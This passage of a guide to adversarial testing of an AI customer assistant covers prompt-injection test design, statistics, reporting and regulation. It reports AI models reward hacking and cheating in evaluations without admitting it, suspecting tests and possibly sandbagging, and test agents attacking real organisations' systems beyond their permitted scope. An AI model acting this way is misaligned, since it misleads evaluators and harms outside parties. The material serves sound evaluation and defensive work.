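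If the method instead succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones, a clean campaign is only 1.5 times as likely with an acceptable system as with an unsafe one. Five clean campaigns in a row give 2.92 bits of evidence, less than the other method gives in one. If the method succeeds against 90% of both, clean campaigns provide no evidence, however many there are. This might be true of a very skilled attacker, since acceptable systems can still be broken, and someone who breaks nearly everything may fail only because of an off day.

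A fixed list of prompts provides evidence much more slowly. A tester would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to get 3.17 bits of evidence that a model fails on one prompt in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000.

Kaur made up these rates to illustrate the method, and measuring real ones is hard. If the tester runs ten campaigns against a control and nine succeed, the 95% interval for *q*₁ runs from about 55% to almost 100%. At the lower end, with *q*₀ at 10%, a clean campaign gives about one bit instead of three. Estimating *q*₀ is even harder because it requires a system that everyone agrees is acceptable. A tester can instead use a deliberately high guess, which gives a cautious answer. Kaur says laboratories routinely build vulnerable reference models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against them. A mail-order firm can afford only one campaign on a control, but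 that would at least catch an attack that doesn't work at all.

### Broken scenarios, refusals and familiar attacks

A scenario is broken if the attack could not succeed no matter how weak the product is. For example, the planted email might ask for a refund on an order that doesn't exist in the test data. The usual sign is that the attack fails on every system, including the control. Testers can catch most broken scenarios by sending a genuine refund request through each one and confirming that the assistant pays it.

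Experienced testers make these mistakes too. When METR (2026) revised the software tasks it uses to measure models' abilities, it removed 15 of the 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, generally because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could easily pass by a shortcut. Nobody is likely to complain about an impossible task in an attack test, because it makes the product look safer, whereas in a test of ability it makes the model look weaker than it is.

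If a language model writes the attacks, it may refuse to write some of them, and careless test software will email the refusal to the assistant and record a blocked attack. Timeouts and error messages can also inflate the score. The tester should read a sample of the outgoing emails and count invalid attempts separately, as OpenAI recommends for refusals in tests of ability. Developers can also supply a version of their model that refuses less. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the company gave one to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI. CAISI's experts used it when the launch version refused to help with a hacking test.

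Contamination means that test items or their answers were in a model's training data, or that an agent could look them up during the test. OpenAI advises evaluators to use new or private tasks, and to check whether a model can reproduce details of a task before starting it. In an attack test, resisting published attacks much better than new ones of the same type is a sign of contamination. A retest is especially at risk because the vendor can read the first round of emails in its own logs. The tester should write extra attacks at the start and save them for the retest.

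### Changes during the test

The tester can check whether the vendor left the product unchanged during the test, as it may have promised to. She picks one attack that works about half the time and sends it 20 times on the first day and 20 times on the last. If it works ten times at first and only twice at the end, something has probably changed. An attack that always fails wouldn't reveal a tightened filter, because it would fail both before and after the change. If no attack works often enough, she can count a milder reaction, such as the assistant looking up the order.

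She should also compare the version she received with the one the claim is about. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI could not check the repair to GPT-5.5 because of "a configuration issue" in the copy it received.

Changes to the test also matter. METR moved its tests to different software in January 2026, and OpenAI praises it for reporting the move and re-evaluating models afterwards. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A tester who changes a scoring rule halfway through should also apply the new rule to earlier results, which requires having kept the raw logs.

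### Shortcuts

A model takes a shortcut when it gets credit in a test without doing what the tester meant to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking or cheating. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. OpenAI reports that the first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from shortcuts, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

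The problem was worse with GPT-5.6 Sol, as METR (2026) reported in June. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

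METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI shared. That seems a reasonable fallback, but it relies partly on OpenAI's own figures.

METR normally runs each task six times, flags suspicious runs with software and by hand, and has several people review them before settling the scores. The whole evaluation takes at least a week or two. METR also believes the wording of the prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat, so testers should state the rules plainly and record their wording.

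AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, studies the same behaviour in AISI's hacking tests. It defines cheating as reaching a goal by an action outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model meant to deceive. Every model in the study tried to cheat at least sometimes. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports five models and a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more, and AISI thinks training methods have a large effect.

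Asking a model whether it cheated doesn't work well, because the models didn't reliably admit it and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. AISI therefore uses a second language model to scan the full record of each run, and people to review the records behind its published results. It treats the measured rates of cheating as minimums because the scan may miss cases. To the best of AISI's knowledge, no undetected cheating affected the published results, though this depends on its reviewers recognising cheating.

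In the mail-order test, the attacking software might find a way to edit the refund records without fooling the assistant. A refund with no matching action in the assistant's log would be a sign of this. The tester should repeat every success from an ordinary email account, since an outside fraudster would have to use one too.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use, or it might sandbag, meaning it deliberately performs worse to hide an ability. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by letting it learn that a high score could lead its developers to remove the ability or block its release. This gave the model a reason to score below 50%, but it answered 99.6% of the questions correctly.

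In 52% of those samples, however, the model's reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Sometimes it named the type of test. In a comparison version without the incentive to do badly, the figure was 0%.

The result is good evidence that GPT-5.5 didn't hide its ability in this test, but weaker evidence of what it would do if it believed the threat was real. The 52% suspicion rate doesn't show that the model was only pretending to be honest, because suspicion may not have been why it answered correctly. The contrast with 0% suggests that the story about consequences made the model suspect a test, so a more convincing story might lower the figure. Across Apollo's tests, the rate was 22.1%, up from 17.3% and 11.7% for early versions of two previous models. All these figures count only suspicions that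 the models wrote down.

A model may sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on a test. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists evidence of both sandbagging and strong test awareness in a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Apollo examined in 2025. Models can also misjudge what a test is for. The news site Forkast describes an Apollo test in which a model, apparently GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to game the scoring in some samples but was completely wrong about what was being measured in about 70% of them.

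A clean result is worth less in Kaur's calculation if the product recognises the test, because attacks may then succeed less often against it than against an unsuspecting control. Sending more emails may not help much, because if the assistant becomes cautious as soon as it suspects a test, all 300 emails measure how it behaves when cautious.

The tester can make her emails look like real ones, with ordinary names and believable orders instead of "Test Customer 7". She can then send the same attacks in an obviously artificial form and compare the success rates. If the realistic ones work more often, the assistant may be reacting to signs that it is being tested. With the vendor's permission, she could also try a few harmless attacks on the live product to check whether the staging copy itself reveals the test.

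### Test environments connected to the real world

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its hacking tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Willison (2026) quotes the company as saying that the incidents involved six runs, and that its prompts had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models did have internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

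The Record reports that in one case the model attacked a real company with the same name as a fictional target. OpenAI disclosed a similar accident in another of Irregular's tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later review brought Anthropic's total to four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner.

Irregular argued that the public disclosures concerned "a single evaluation scenario" and were not materially separate incidents. A critic told The Record that a shared cause doesn't make several incidents into one. Counting causes helps decide what to repair, but the number of organisations affected is a better measure of the damage. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical for realistic tests because real attackers use the internet. CyberScoop reports that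 the company plans to document its test set-ups better and improve its monitoring of logs.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an incident at AISI that same month with a different cause. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters to test the models' full capabilities. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, though AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. In some runs, an incorrect prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, so a broken task probably contributed. It can't be the whole explanation, because agents with correct instructions sometimes took unauthorised actions too.

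AISI's general security monitoring noticed unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. Monitoring designed for the test could have caught the behaviour sooner. AISI is now adding such monitoring, along with tighter network controls and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

These faults can do harm, and they also spoil the measurement, because an agent that has reached a real company's website is no longer attempting the task the tester designed. The tester can detect them by looking for traffic to any address that isn't on the list of permitted targets. She should also test whether the environment is sealed rather than rely on a prompt or a contract that says it is. For the mail-order assistant, she can try to send a harmless message from the staging copy to an outside mailbox and confirm that it never arrives. The invented customers also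 need addresses that nobody can register, such as ones ending in ".example".

### A record of every run

Anthropic could look for past incidents because it had kept records of its runs. A small firm that hires a testing company may have no way to learn whether a fault discovered three months later affected its own test. A commentary in SC Media proposes that the evaluator supply a dated record of each run with:

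- the version of the harness or test environment
- the network access that was actually in force
- the list of permitted targets
- the model and safeguard settings
- whether other customers shared the environment
- a reference number for the stored evidence

The commentary also suggests two contract terms. The evaluator would have to tell customers about any serious defect in a configuration their runs had used, even if someone else's test revealed it. Customers could also ask which of their past runs a defect had affected.

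Keeping these records is one columnist's proposal, not an established standard, and it wouldn't have prevented the July incidents. But it takes little work compared with reconstructing a test from half-deleted logs. If the mail-order firm does its own testing, a spreadsheet with one row per batch of emails would be enough, as long as somebody fills it in at the time.

### Before believing a pass or a fail

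If the answer to any of these questions is no, the tester should fix the fault and repeat all the runs it could have affected, including those whose results she liked.

Before believing a pass:

- Did the same attacks succeed against a control with realistic weaknesses?
- Did every scenario allow a genuine refund?
- Did the emails arrive, and did they contain real attacks?
- Were some of the attacks new to the vendor?
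- Did realistic emails do no better than obviously artificial ones?

Before believing a fail:

- Does the assistant's own log show the harmful action?
- Can somebody repeat the success from an ordinary email account?
- Did the checking program stay silent on ordinary emails?
- Were the filters and settings the ones named in the claim?

Before believing either:

- Did the repeated attack work about as often on the last day as on the first?
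- Did all traffic stay within the permitted targets?
- Does every run have a record?

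## Reporting a finding and getting a response

Suppose nine of the tester's 300 emails get the mail-order assistant to pay refunds it shouldn't, and she finds no fault in the test. Nine exceeds the threshold of seven she set beforehand, so the result contradicts the vendor's 99% claim. The firm wants the flaw repaired, and other buyers would want to know about it, but a careless announcement would also teach fraudsters how to exploit it.

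### From a failure to a repair

The tester should first reproduce the failures. She can send each of the nine emails another 20 times, and ask a colleague to repeat one attack using only her written instructions. An email that works six times in 20 still exposes a serious flaw. The vendor needs to know the rate, because its staff might otherwise try the email once and conclude that nothing is wrong.

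She then rates the severity, which depends on how much damage a success does, how often the attack works, how much effort it takes and whether the harm can be undone. Nine successes in 300 is 3%, so at £50 a refund a fraudster would make an average of £1.50 per email, and emails cost almost nothing to send. A leak of customers' addresses would probably deserve a higher rating even if it happened only once in 300 emails, because the firm can absorb a lost refund but can't reverse a leak. Rating damage and likelihood separately helps if the vendor disputes the result, because the vendor then has to say which rating it thinks is wrong.

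Next she tells the vendor privately, preferably through a security contact, and includes the emails, logs, product version and instructions for repeating the attack. Meanwhile the firm can protect itself by having a person approve every refund.

She and the vendor should agree on a date after which she may publish, because otherwise the vendor can keep asking for another month. In software security, 90 days is common. A shorter period makes sense if fraudsters are already using the trick, and a longer one if the flaw is in the underlying model, which the vendor can't repair itself.

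After the repair, the tester tries again. Patricia Paskov of AVERI, the institute that tested Gemini on hidden prompts, described this to NPR as a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before a developer decides whether to release a model. The tester should start with the old emails. If an email used to work half the time, five failures in a row are good evidence that the repair helped, because they would happen only about 3% of the time if the repair had made no difference. If the email used to work one time in ten, she needs 29 failures in a row for similar confidence.

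The vendor could pass that retest by blocking only those nine emails, so the tester should also send reworded versions and the new attacks she saved from the first round. If the old emails fail and the reworded ones succeed, the vendor has blocked the wording and left the flaw in place. She should also include genuine refund requests, in case the repair blocks them too. If the vendor wants to advertise 99% again, she needs a full new sample that excludes the emails the vendor has already seen.

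Then she can publish the type of attack, the number of tries, the success rate, the product version and whether the repair worked. She should leave out the wording of any attack that still works on this product or on others built on the same model. If the date passes without a repair, she can still publish the success rate and the type of attack, which is enough for other buyers to stop automatic refunds.

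### A common form for flaw reports

This procedure assumes that the tester has a contract and the vendor answers emails. Most people who come across a flaw in an AI system have neither. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025), a talk on proposals Longpre developed with experts from universities, companies and civil society, describes what these people usually do. Some tell nobody, because they don't know where or how to report the flaw. Others email one company, or post the flaw on social media so that nobody else gets the credit first.

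Longpre praises the developers' own testing teams but thinks they can't cover everything. He estimates that about a billion people use these systems, in many languages that the testers may not speak fluently. A lawyer, a doctor or a journalist may notice a flaw that a security engineer wouldn't.

The first part of the proposal is a standard form with the details a company needs to reproduce a flaw and decide how urgent it is. The second is a way to send one report to everyone who can help. A report of a jailbreak that works on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta should reach all four companies. If somebody has planted harmful examples in training data, the report may also need to go to the data's supplier and to companies that build products on the affected models. A report about the mail-order assistant would go to the vendor and the developer of the underlying model.

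Longpre also wants legal protection and payment for people who report flaws. Both already exist for ordinary software, where Google alone paid researchers $12 million in a year. In April 2025, AI companies had only begun to reward people for reporting other kinds of flaws, such as jailbreaks, and offered them no equivalent legal protection. Some companies have since adopted safe harbours, which partly address this.

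Sending a report to many companies increases the risk that a jailbreak leaks before developers repair it. That risk seems worth accepting for a flaw that several models share, because otherwise one developer repairs it and the others stay exposed. Submitting a form also can't make any company act on the report.

### What the report has to contain

Kaur proposes a 22-field template for reporting a test in which no attack succeeded. The fields include the unit of counting, the number of trials and successes, the confidence bounds, and how often the same method succeeds against a system known to be vulnerable. She reviewed nine documents from frontier developers and found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both harmful responses and trials.

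The template uses the letter *m* for two different quantities, which could mislead a careful reader. In one field it means the number of responses to each prompt, but in the formula for effective sample size it has to mean the number of related prompts in a group. Suppose the tester sends 12 tricks in 25 wordings each, once per wording, with a correlation of 0.1. If she sets *m* to 1, the number of responses per prompt, the formula gives 300 independent attacks. With the correct value of 25, it gives about 88.

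Kaur says developers already have all the data the template asks for. That is optimistic, given how hard it is to estimate a method's success rate against an acceptable system. The template also has no field for recording the judge's mistakes or which safeguards were on.

STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, covers both. Its first version has 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model knows things that would help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It doesn't cover red teaming, but most of its questions apply just as well to an attack test. This table combines the two for the nine-refund result, with invented details:

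| What to report | Who asks for it | Entry for the mail-order test |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version and active safeguards | STREAM | Version 4.2, default filters on |
| Threat model | Both | An outsider who can send one email and read the reply |
| Unit of counting and number of trials | Both | 300 separately written emails, each sent once |
| Number of successes, in the same unit | Kaur | 9 |
| Margin of error | Both | 95% interval from 1.4% to 5.6% |
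| How the judge worked and who checked it | STREAM | A program read the refund records, and the tester checked every success by hand |
| Result on a vulnerable system | Kaur | 84 of 300 succeeded with the filters off |
| An example | STREAM | One email that no longer works |
| What would have changed the conclusion | STREAM | Six successes or fewer would not have contradicted the claim |
| Disagreements about the result | STREAM | The vendor disputes two of the nine |

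*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. The reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the most detailed at the time. Of the 23 criteria in the paper's summary, eight were fully met by at least one report and another eight were only partly met. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question and stating what evidence would overturn the conclusion. The best-reported test in the Gemini document at least partly met only five of 19 applicable criteria. All three reports came out before STREAM did, so the comparison can't show that developers ignored it, and practice may have changed since.

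OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. It had asked the models to choose a single correct answer from a list. When SecureBio, which created the test, asked both models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but not that this format could hide a difference between the models.

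### Wording the result

A report's conclusion should be hard to misquote, because many readers will see nothing else. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure test results tell us much outside the specific settings of the test. The wording therefore has to include those settings. If no attack succeeds, the tester could write:

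> None of 300 separately written emails, each sent once to version 4.2 with its default filters on, obtained an undeserved refund or another customer's address. At 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of emails like these would succeed. With the filters off, 84 of the same emails succeeded. The test did not cover attackers who send repeated emails or practise on their own account.

For the nine refunds:

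> Nine of 300 separately written emails, each sent once to version 4.2 with its default filters on, resulted in an undeserved refund. That is a 3% success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4% to 5.6%. If the true rate were 1%, nine or more successes would happen about 0.4% of the time. The result contradicts the vendor's claim to block 99% of prompt injections, as the test plan defines them.

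And if four had succeeded:

> Four of 300 separately written emails, each sent once to version 4.2 with its default filters on, led to an undeserved refund. The 95% interval for the success rate is 0.4% to 3.4%. This is consistent with the claimed rate of 1% but does not confirm it.

None of these describes the product as "safe" or "certified", or as having "passed". The third will disappoint everyone who paid for the test, and the tester may feel some pressure to present the result as better or worse than it was. She should also ask the vendor to quote the paragraph in full or not at all, because the first sentence of the clean result could mislead buyers if it appeared alone on a sales sheet.

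### How often developers respond in public

A clear and accurate report may still achieve nothing. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, Stephen Casper and three colleagues tried to count how often the largest developers respond to outside testers. Casper also led the paper on black-box access.

The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 findings about frontier models. They classed 211 as adverse, meaning that the finding came from evidence about an identifiable model or developer and described a possible hazard of a kind the developers' own safety frameworks recognise. Of those, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

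They found that the company had publicly documented a specific and proportionate response to 25 of the 179 findings, and they found no such response to the other 154 (86%).

A response counts only if the company has taken a specific step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The company must also have documented the step publicly and explicitly credited the finding. A general statement that the company takes safety seriously wouldn't count, and neither would an unannounced repair. For example, OpenAI's repair of the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra would count only if OpenAI itself described it and credited SecureBio.

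Companies may therefore have ignored far fewer than 86% of the findings. A company may have a good reason to keep quiet about a repair, since describing a new safeguard can help attackers, or it may not want to admit that the flaw existed. It may also have been working on the repair before the outside report arrived, in which case crediting the report would be wrong. The study covers only published findings, and developers may respond more or less readily to testers who report in confidence.

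Still, a buyer deciding whether to trust a product can't take an unannounced repair into account. Outside testers can't check it either, which is probably the more serious problem, because the repair may work no better than the vendor's filter for nine old emails. The study is good evidence that outsiders usually can't tell whether their findings led to anything, but it is weak evidence about what happens inside the companies.

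The researchers found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had a documented influence on government policy, but only one led to binding action. They compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs similar formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up.

### What can compel a response

Several laws and agreements now deal with outside assessment of AI, but none requires both adversarial testing and an outside audit of practices.

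| Measure | Adversarial testing | Audit of practices |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's contract | Only if the parties write it in | Only if the parties write it in |
| US consumer-protection law | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, by developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | No general duty to hire an outside auditor |
| Illinois SB 315 | No explicit requirement | Yes, every year from 2028 for large frontier developers |
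| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | No, but they regulate who may carry one out |
| White House accord | No | A voluntary pledge of outside assessment |

For the mail-order firm, the contract is the most useful of these. The firm can attach its rewritten version of the 99% claim and give the vendor 30 days to repair any confirmed failure. It can also ask for a free retest and the right to leave with a refund if the product fails again. Without such terms, the firm may have to argue about what a sales sheet promised. Suing over a £50-a-month subscription would rarely be worth the lawyer's fees, so a right to leave is more useful in practice than a right to damages.

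Consumer-protection law applies to what a company says about its product, so the FTC could act against Workado and Evolv without a law requiring them to test. A tester's report can help a regulator bring such a case, particularly if it gives the exact claim, version and count. But regulators pursue few cases and usually act long after customers have paid.

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring the kind of test this tester ran. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most powerful ones, to conduct and document adversarial testing, but their own staff can do it. The EU's code of practice also asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code doesn't specify what that means. A developer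 could argue that four days with a login was appropriate, and an evaluator would find little in the text to dispute it.

Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits of large AI developers but doesn't require adversarial testing. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, the law covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. From 2028, those large developers must publish a safety framework, pay an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, and publish a redacted summary of the audit. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to evaluate catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. A developer could use adversarial testing for these evaluations, but Hunton's summary of the law doesn't mention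 any particular method.

The maximum penalty under the Illinois law is $3 million per violation, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Only the state's attorney general can seek it, and private citizens have no right to sue under the law. A ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance takes effect in January 2027, a year before the audits, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. National Law Review also expects the new documents to affect contracts between vendors and their customers. From 2028, the mail-order firm could ask its vendor for the audit summary of the underlying model's developer, but the summary would probably contain nothing about refunds.

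TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that an Illinois bill would make private firms judge safety without a national standard. That is a fair concern about the quality of the first audits. OpenAI and Anthropic nonetheless supported the bill, which passed the Illinois House 110–0.

California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the same day in September 2026. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is easy to misread on this point, but the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) is explicit. SB 813 lets a state agency designate auditors as "independent verification organizations", which may charge the companies they assess market rates but may not accept payment that depends on the result. The audits it covers examine internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to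 comply with state law. A tester who sends planted emails for a mail-order firm probably isn't doing that kind of audit.

From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells these audits to register. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists a ban on auditors negotiating for a job with the company they are auditing, which would close one of the gaps Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, each audit report must state its limits and include steps to fix any deficiencies. That is close to the documented response the Belfer researchers were looking for. But the auditor gives the report to the company, so the public may never see it.

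The White House accord of September 2026 has the largest signatories but is the least binding. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions. They also pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing their safety practices. A company that broke this pledge would be embarrassed, but the accord sets no penalty.

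### When a mandate makes things worse

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, supports outside assessment but warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

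The newer laws have some of the same weaknesses. Illinois asks auditors to check whether a developer follows its own framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could get an excellent audit. The law also focuses on catastrophic risks, which leaves out nearly everything that could go wrong at a mail-order firm.

California's risk is closer to the third warning. Under SB 813, if someone sues a company for harm its AI caused, an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A company could therefore pay for an audit of its paperwork and cite it in court, even if nobody had ever tested the product that did the harm by attacking it. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a similar pilot in Connecticut, where the state may approve up to five certifying organisations. Their approval would help a company in court without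 fully shielding it. LawAI objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own certifiers. California's ban on paying auditors by result helps with this, but developers could still avoid hiring an auditor known to be strict.

Legislators could reduce these problems by requiring auditors to see results from tests the developer didn't design, and by requiring the developer to publish what it did about each serious finding. Publishing this would take little extra work for a developer that had already fixed the flaw.

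## What testing costs a small organisation, and a plan it can afford

A thorough test of the mail-order firm's assistant would probably cost more than the firm pays the vendor in six years. Nearly all of the money would pay for people's time, and very little for computing. Small organisations are usually shorter of staff time than of software.

### What holds small organisations back

Many business leaders don't know that this kind of testing exists. A survey of 1,347 of them in seven British industries found that 98% were familiar with risk assessments but only 35% with red teaming, according to DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024). (DSIT is the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.)

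The smallest firms often have no one on staff to ask about security. DSIT and Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which covered 2,112 businesses, found that 24% of micro businesses had sought security guidance from an outside consultant or IT provider in the past year. One proprietor had asked the family's grandchildren, but said they were "way beyond me and go too deep".

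Specialists have gaps in their knowledge too. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) cites research which found that most company employees who do red teaming know little about language, culture, history or law, and it recommends mixed teams. This helps the mail-order firm a little, because its staff have read thousands of refund requests and know what a believable one looks like. Majumdar and colleagues also note that real attacks are often cruder than the ones in academic papers.

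The skills a small organisation lacks are difficult to hire because outside providers are short of them too. A report from Imperial College London on British defence and security found that skills shortages lead government bodies to seek outside assurance and also limit its supply.

Some of the evidence on time comes from a public consultation on a questionnaire, drafted by the UK government, that helps businesses check how they manage AI but does not test the AI itself. The government's *Government response to the consultation on AI Management Essentials* (2025) reports that some of the 65 respondents said small firms often lack the time, funding and staff for such work. Others found the questionnaire straightforward, and the respondents were volunteers, not a representative sample. But if answering questions about AI is a burden for some firms, a week of adversarial testing will burden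 them more.

Free tools save less of this time than a buyer might expect. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 24 organisations who audit AI systems, and catalogued 390 tools. Well over 100 of the tools measure how a system performs, but only two help to communicate the results, and they found none for managing or cleaning the data. One government auditor said that understanding the data was 90% of the job. The proportions may differ for attack testing today, because the interviewees came through the researchers' own contacts, many of their audits concerned fairness, and the catalogue stops in September 2023.

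Realistic test data is scarce for a related reason. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that fixed test sets poorly match the settings where people use AI, because circumstances can change the outcome so much. The mail-order firm's own inbox is a better source, but somebody has to remove the customers' names and addresses first.

The last barrier is a lack of purchasing power. DSIT and the Home Office report that only 12% of micro businesses and 22% of small ones review the security risks of their immediate suppliers, compared with 48% of large ones. The survey doesn't measure how many would like to but get no answer, but respondents to the UK government consultation complained that firms using a ready-made AI service often can't see the vendor's internal processes or training data. An auditor at a non-profit told Ojewale and colleagues that the people who get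 access are usually those "willing to say nice things" about the technology.

There is little direct evidence on how often vendors refuse test rights or repairs to small customers, so the case for this barrier relies more on reasoning than the case for the others. A vendor that earns £600 a year from a customer would lose money on the contract if its lawyer spent half a day on a testing clause.

### A worked budget

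Suppose the tester has 300 attack goals and allows ten tries at each. Every try needs three model calls: one to write the attack, one for the assistant's response and one to judge it. At 2,000 tokens per call, the test uses

300 × 10 × 3 × 2,000 = 18 million tokens.

At an assumed price of $4 per million tokens, that costs $72, or about £55. Even at $20 per million, it would cost only $360. Prices differ a lot between models, and providers usually charge more for output than for input, so the tester should use the current price list.

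The staff costs below assume £500 a day for a freelance programmer and £200 a day for one of the firm's own employees.

| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 18 million tokens | £55 |
| Connecting the tool and writing the program that checks refunds | 3 programmer days | £1,500 |
| Writing scenarios from the firm's own mail | 3 employee days | £600 |
| Running the test and a vulnerable control | 2 programmer days | £1,000 |
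| Labelling 300 replies by hand, at two minutes each | 1.5 employee days | £300 |
| Reviewing the results and writing the report | 2 employee days | £400 |
| **Total** | | **£3,855** |

Computing is about 1.4% of the total. Running every attack on the control as well would double the first line but add little to the total. The labelling line is small only because a program checks the refund records. Reading all 3,000 replies would take a person 100 hours.

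A small firm that declines to spend £3,855 on a test isn't necessarily being careless. Among British businesses that had a cyber attack or breach in the past year, the median cost of the most disruptive one was £0 by the firms' own estimates, and about one in 20 cost £4,000 or more, according to DSIT and the Home Office. These figures are an imperfect guide, because most of the attacks were phishing and few of the victims would have had software that could pay out money unsupervised.

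The firm could instead have an employee approve each refund. If it makes 20 refunds a week and each approval takes two minutes, that is about 35 hours a year, or £870. Approval also stops attacks that no tester thought of, provided the employee reads each request before approving it. A firm with 500 refunds a week would spend about £21,700 a year on approvals, so a test would be cheap by comparison.

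### Costs that grow steeply

The $72 covers short exchanges. An agent usually rereads everything that has happened so far before it takes each new step, so long tasks cost far more than their length suggests. If each step adds *s* tokens, a task of *n* steps uses about

*s* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

tokens. With 1,000 tokens per step, a three-step task uses 6,000 tokens, the same as the three calls in the budget. A 30-step task uses 465,000. Ten times as many steps therefore cost about 78 times as much, and the bill for 3,000 tries rises from $72 to $5,580. Many providers charge less for text the model has already read, which reduces this but doesn't remove it.

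Adaptive search multiplies the cost again. The Google DeepMind experiment with teams of attacking models allowed 320 tries per scenario. With that many tries instead of ten, the short test would cost up to $2,304 and the 30-step test up to about $179,000. A tester who stops at the first success in each scenario will pay less, but robust products will still cost the most to test because attacks on them use up more of the tries.

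Skilled people cost more per day, and a firm that hires only one can't be sure that person's attacks will be better than the software's. Five days of an expert's time would cost £5,000, assuming a rate of £1,000 a day.

Retesting is easy to leave out of a budget. The first two staff lines, totalling £2,100, are mostly one-off costs. The other £1,755 recurs every time the vendor changes the model, so retesting after four changes a year would cost about £7,000. The firm can limit this by running the full test only after major changes and testing a few dozen emails after smaller ones.

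Some of these costs are falling. An SC Media columnist says that, according to researchers at the 2026 Black Hat security conference, the cost of red-teaming agents is a fraction of what it used to be. The saving is mainly in generating attacks, and someone still has to set up the test and interpret the results.

### Testing in-house

The firm's own staff cost least per day and know the customers. They can also test the product exactly as the firm has set it up, including its refund limit and any added instructions. But they are less skilled at attacking it than experts, so a clean result from them is weaker evidence.

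In-house testing can cost less than the full £3,855, because most of that pays for a programmer and a smaller test done by hand doesn't need one.

### Hiring a firm

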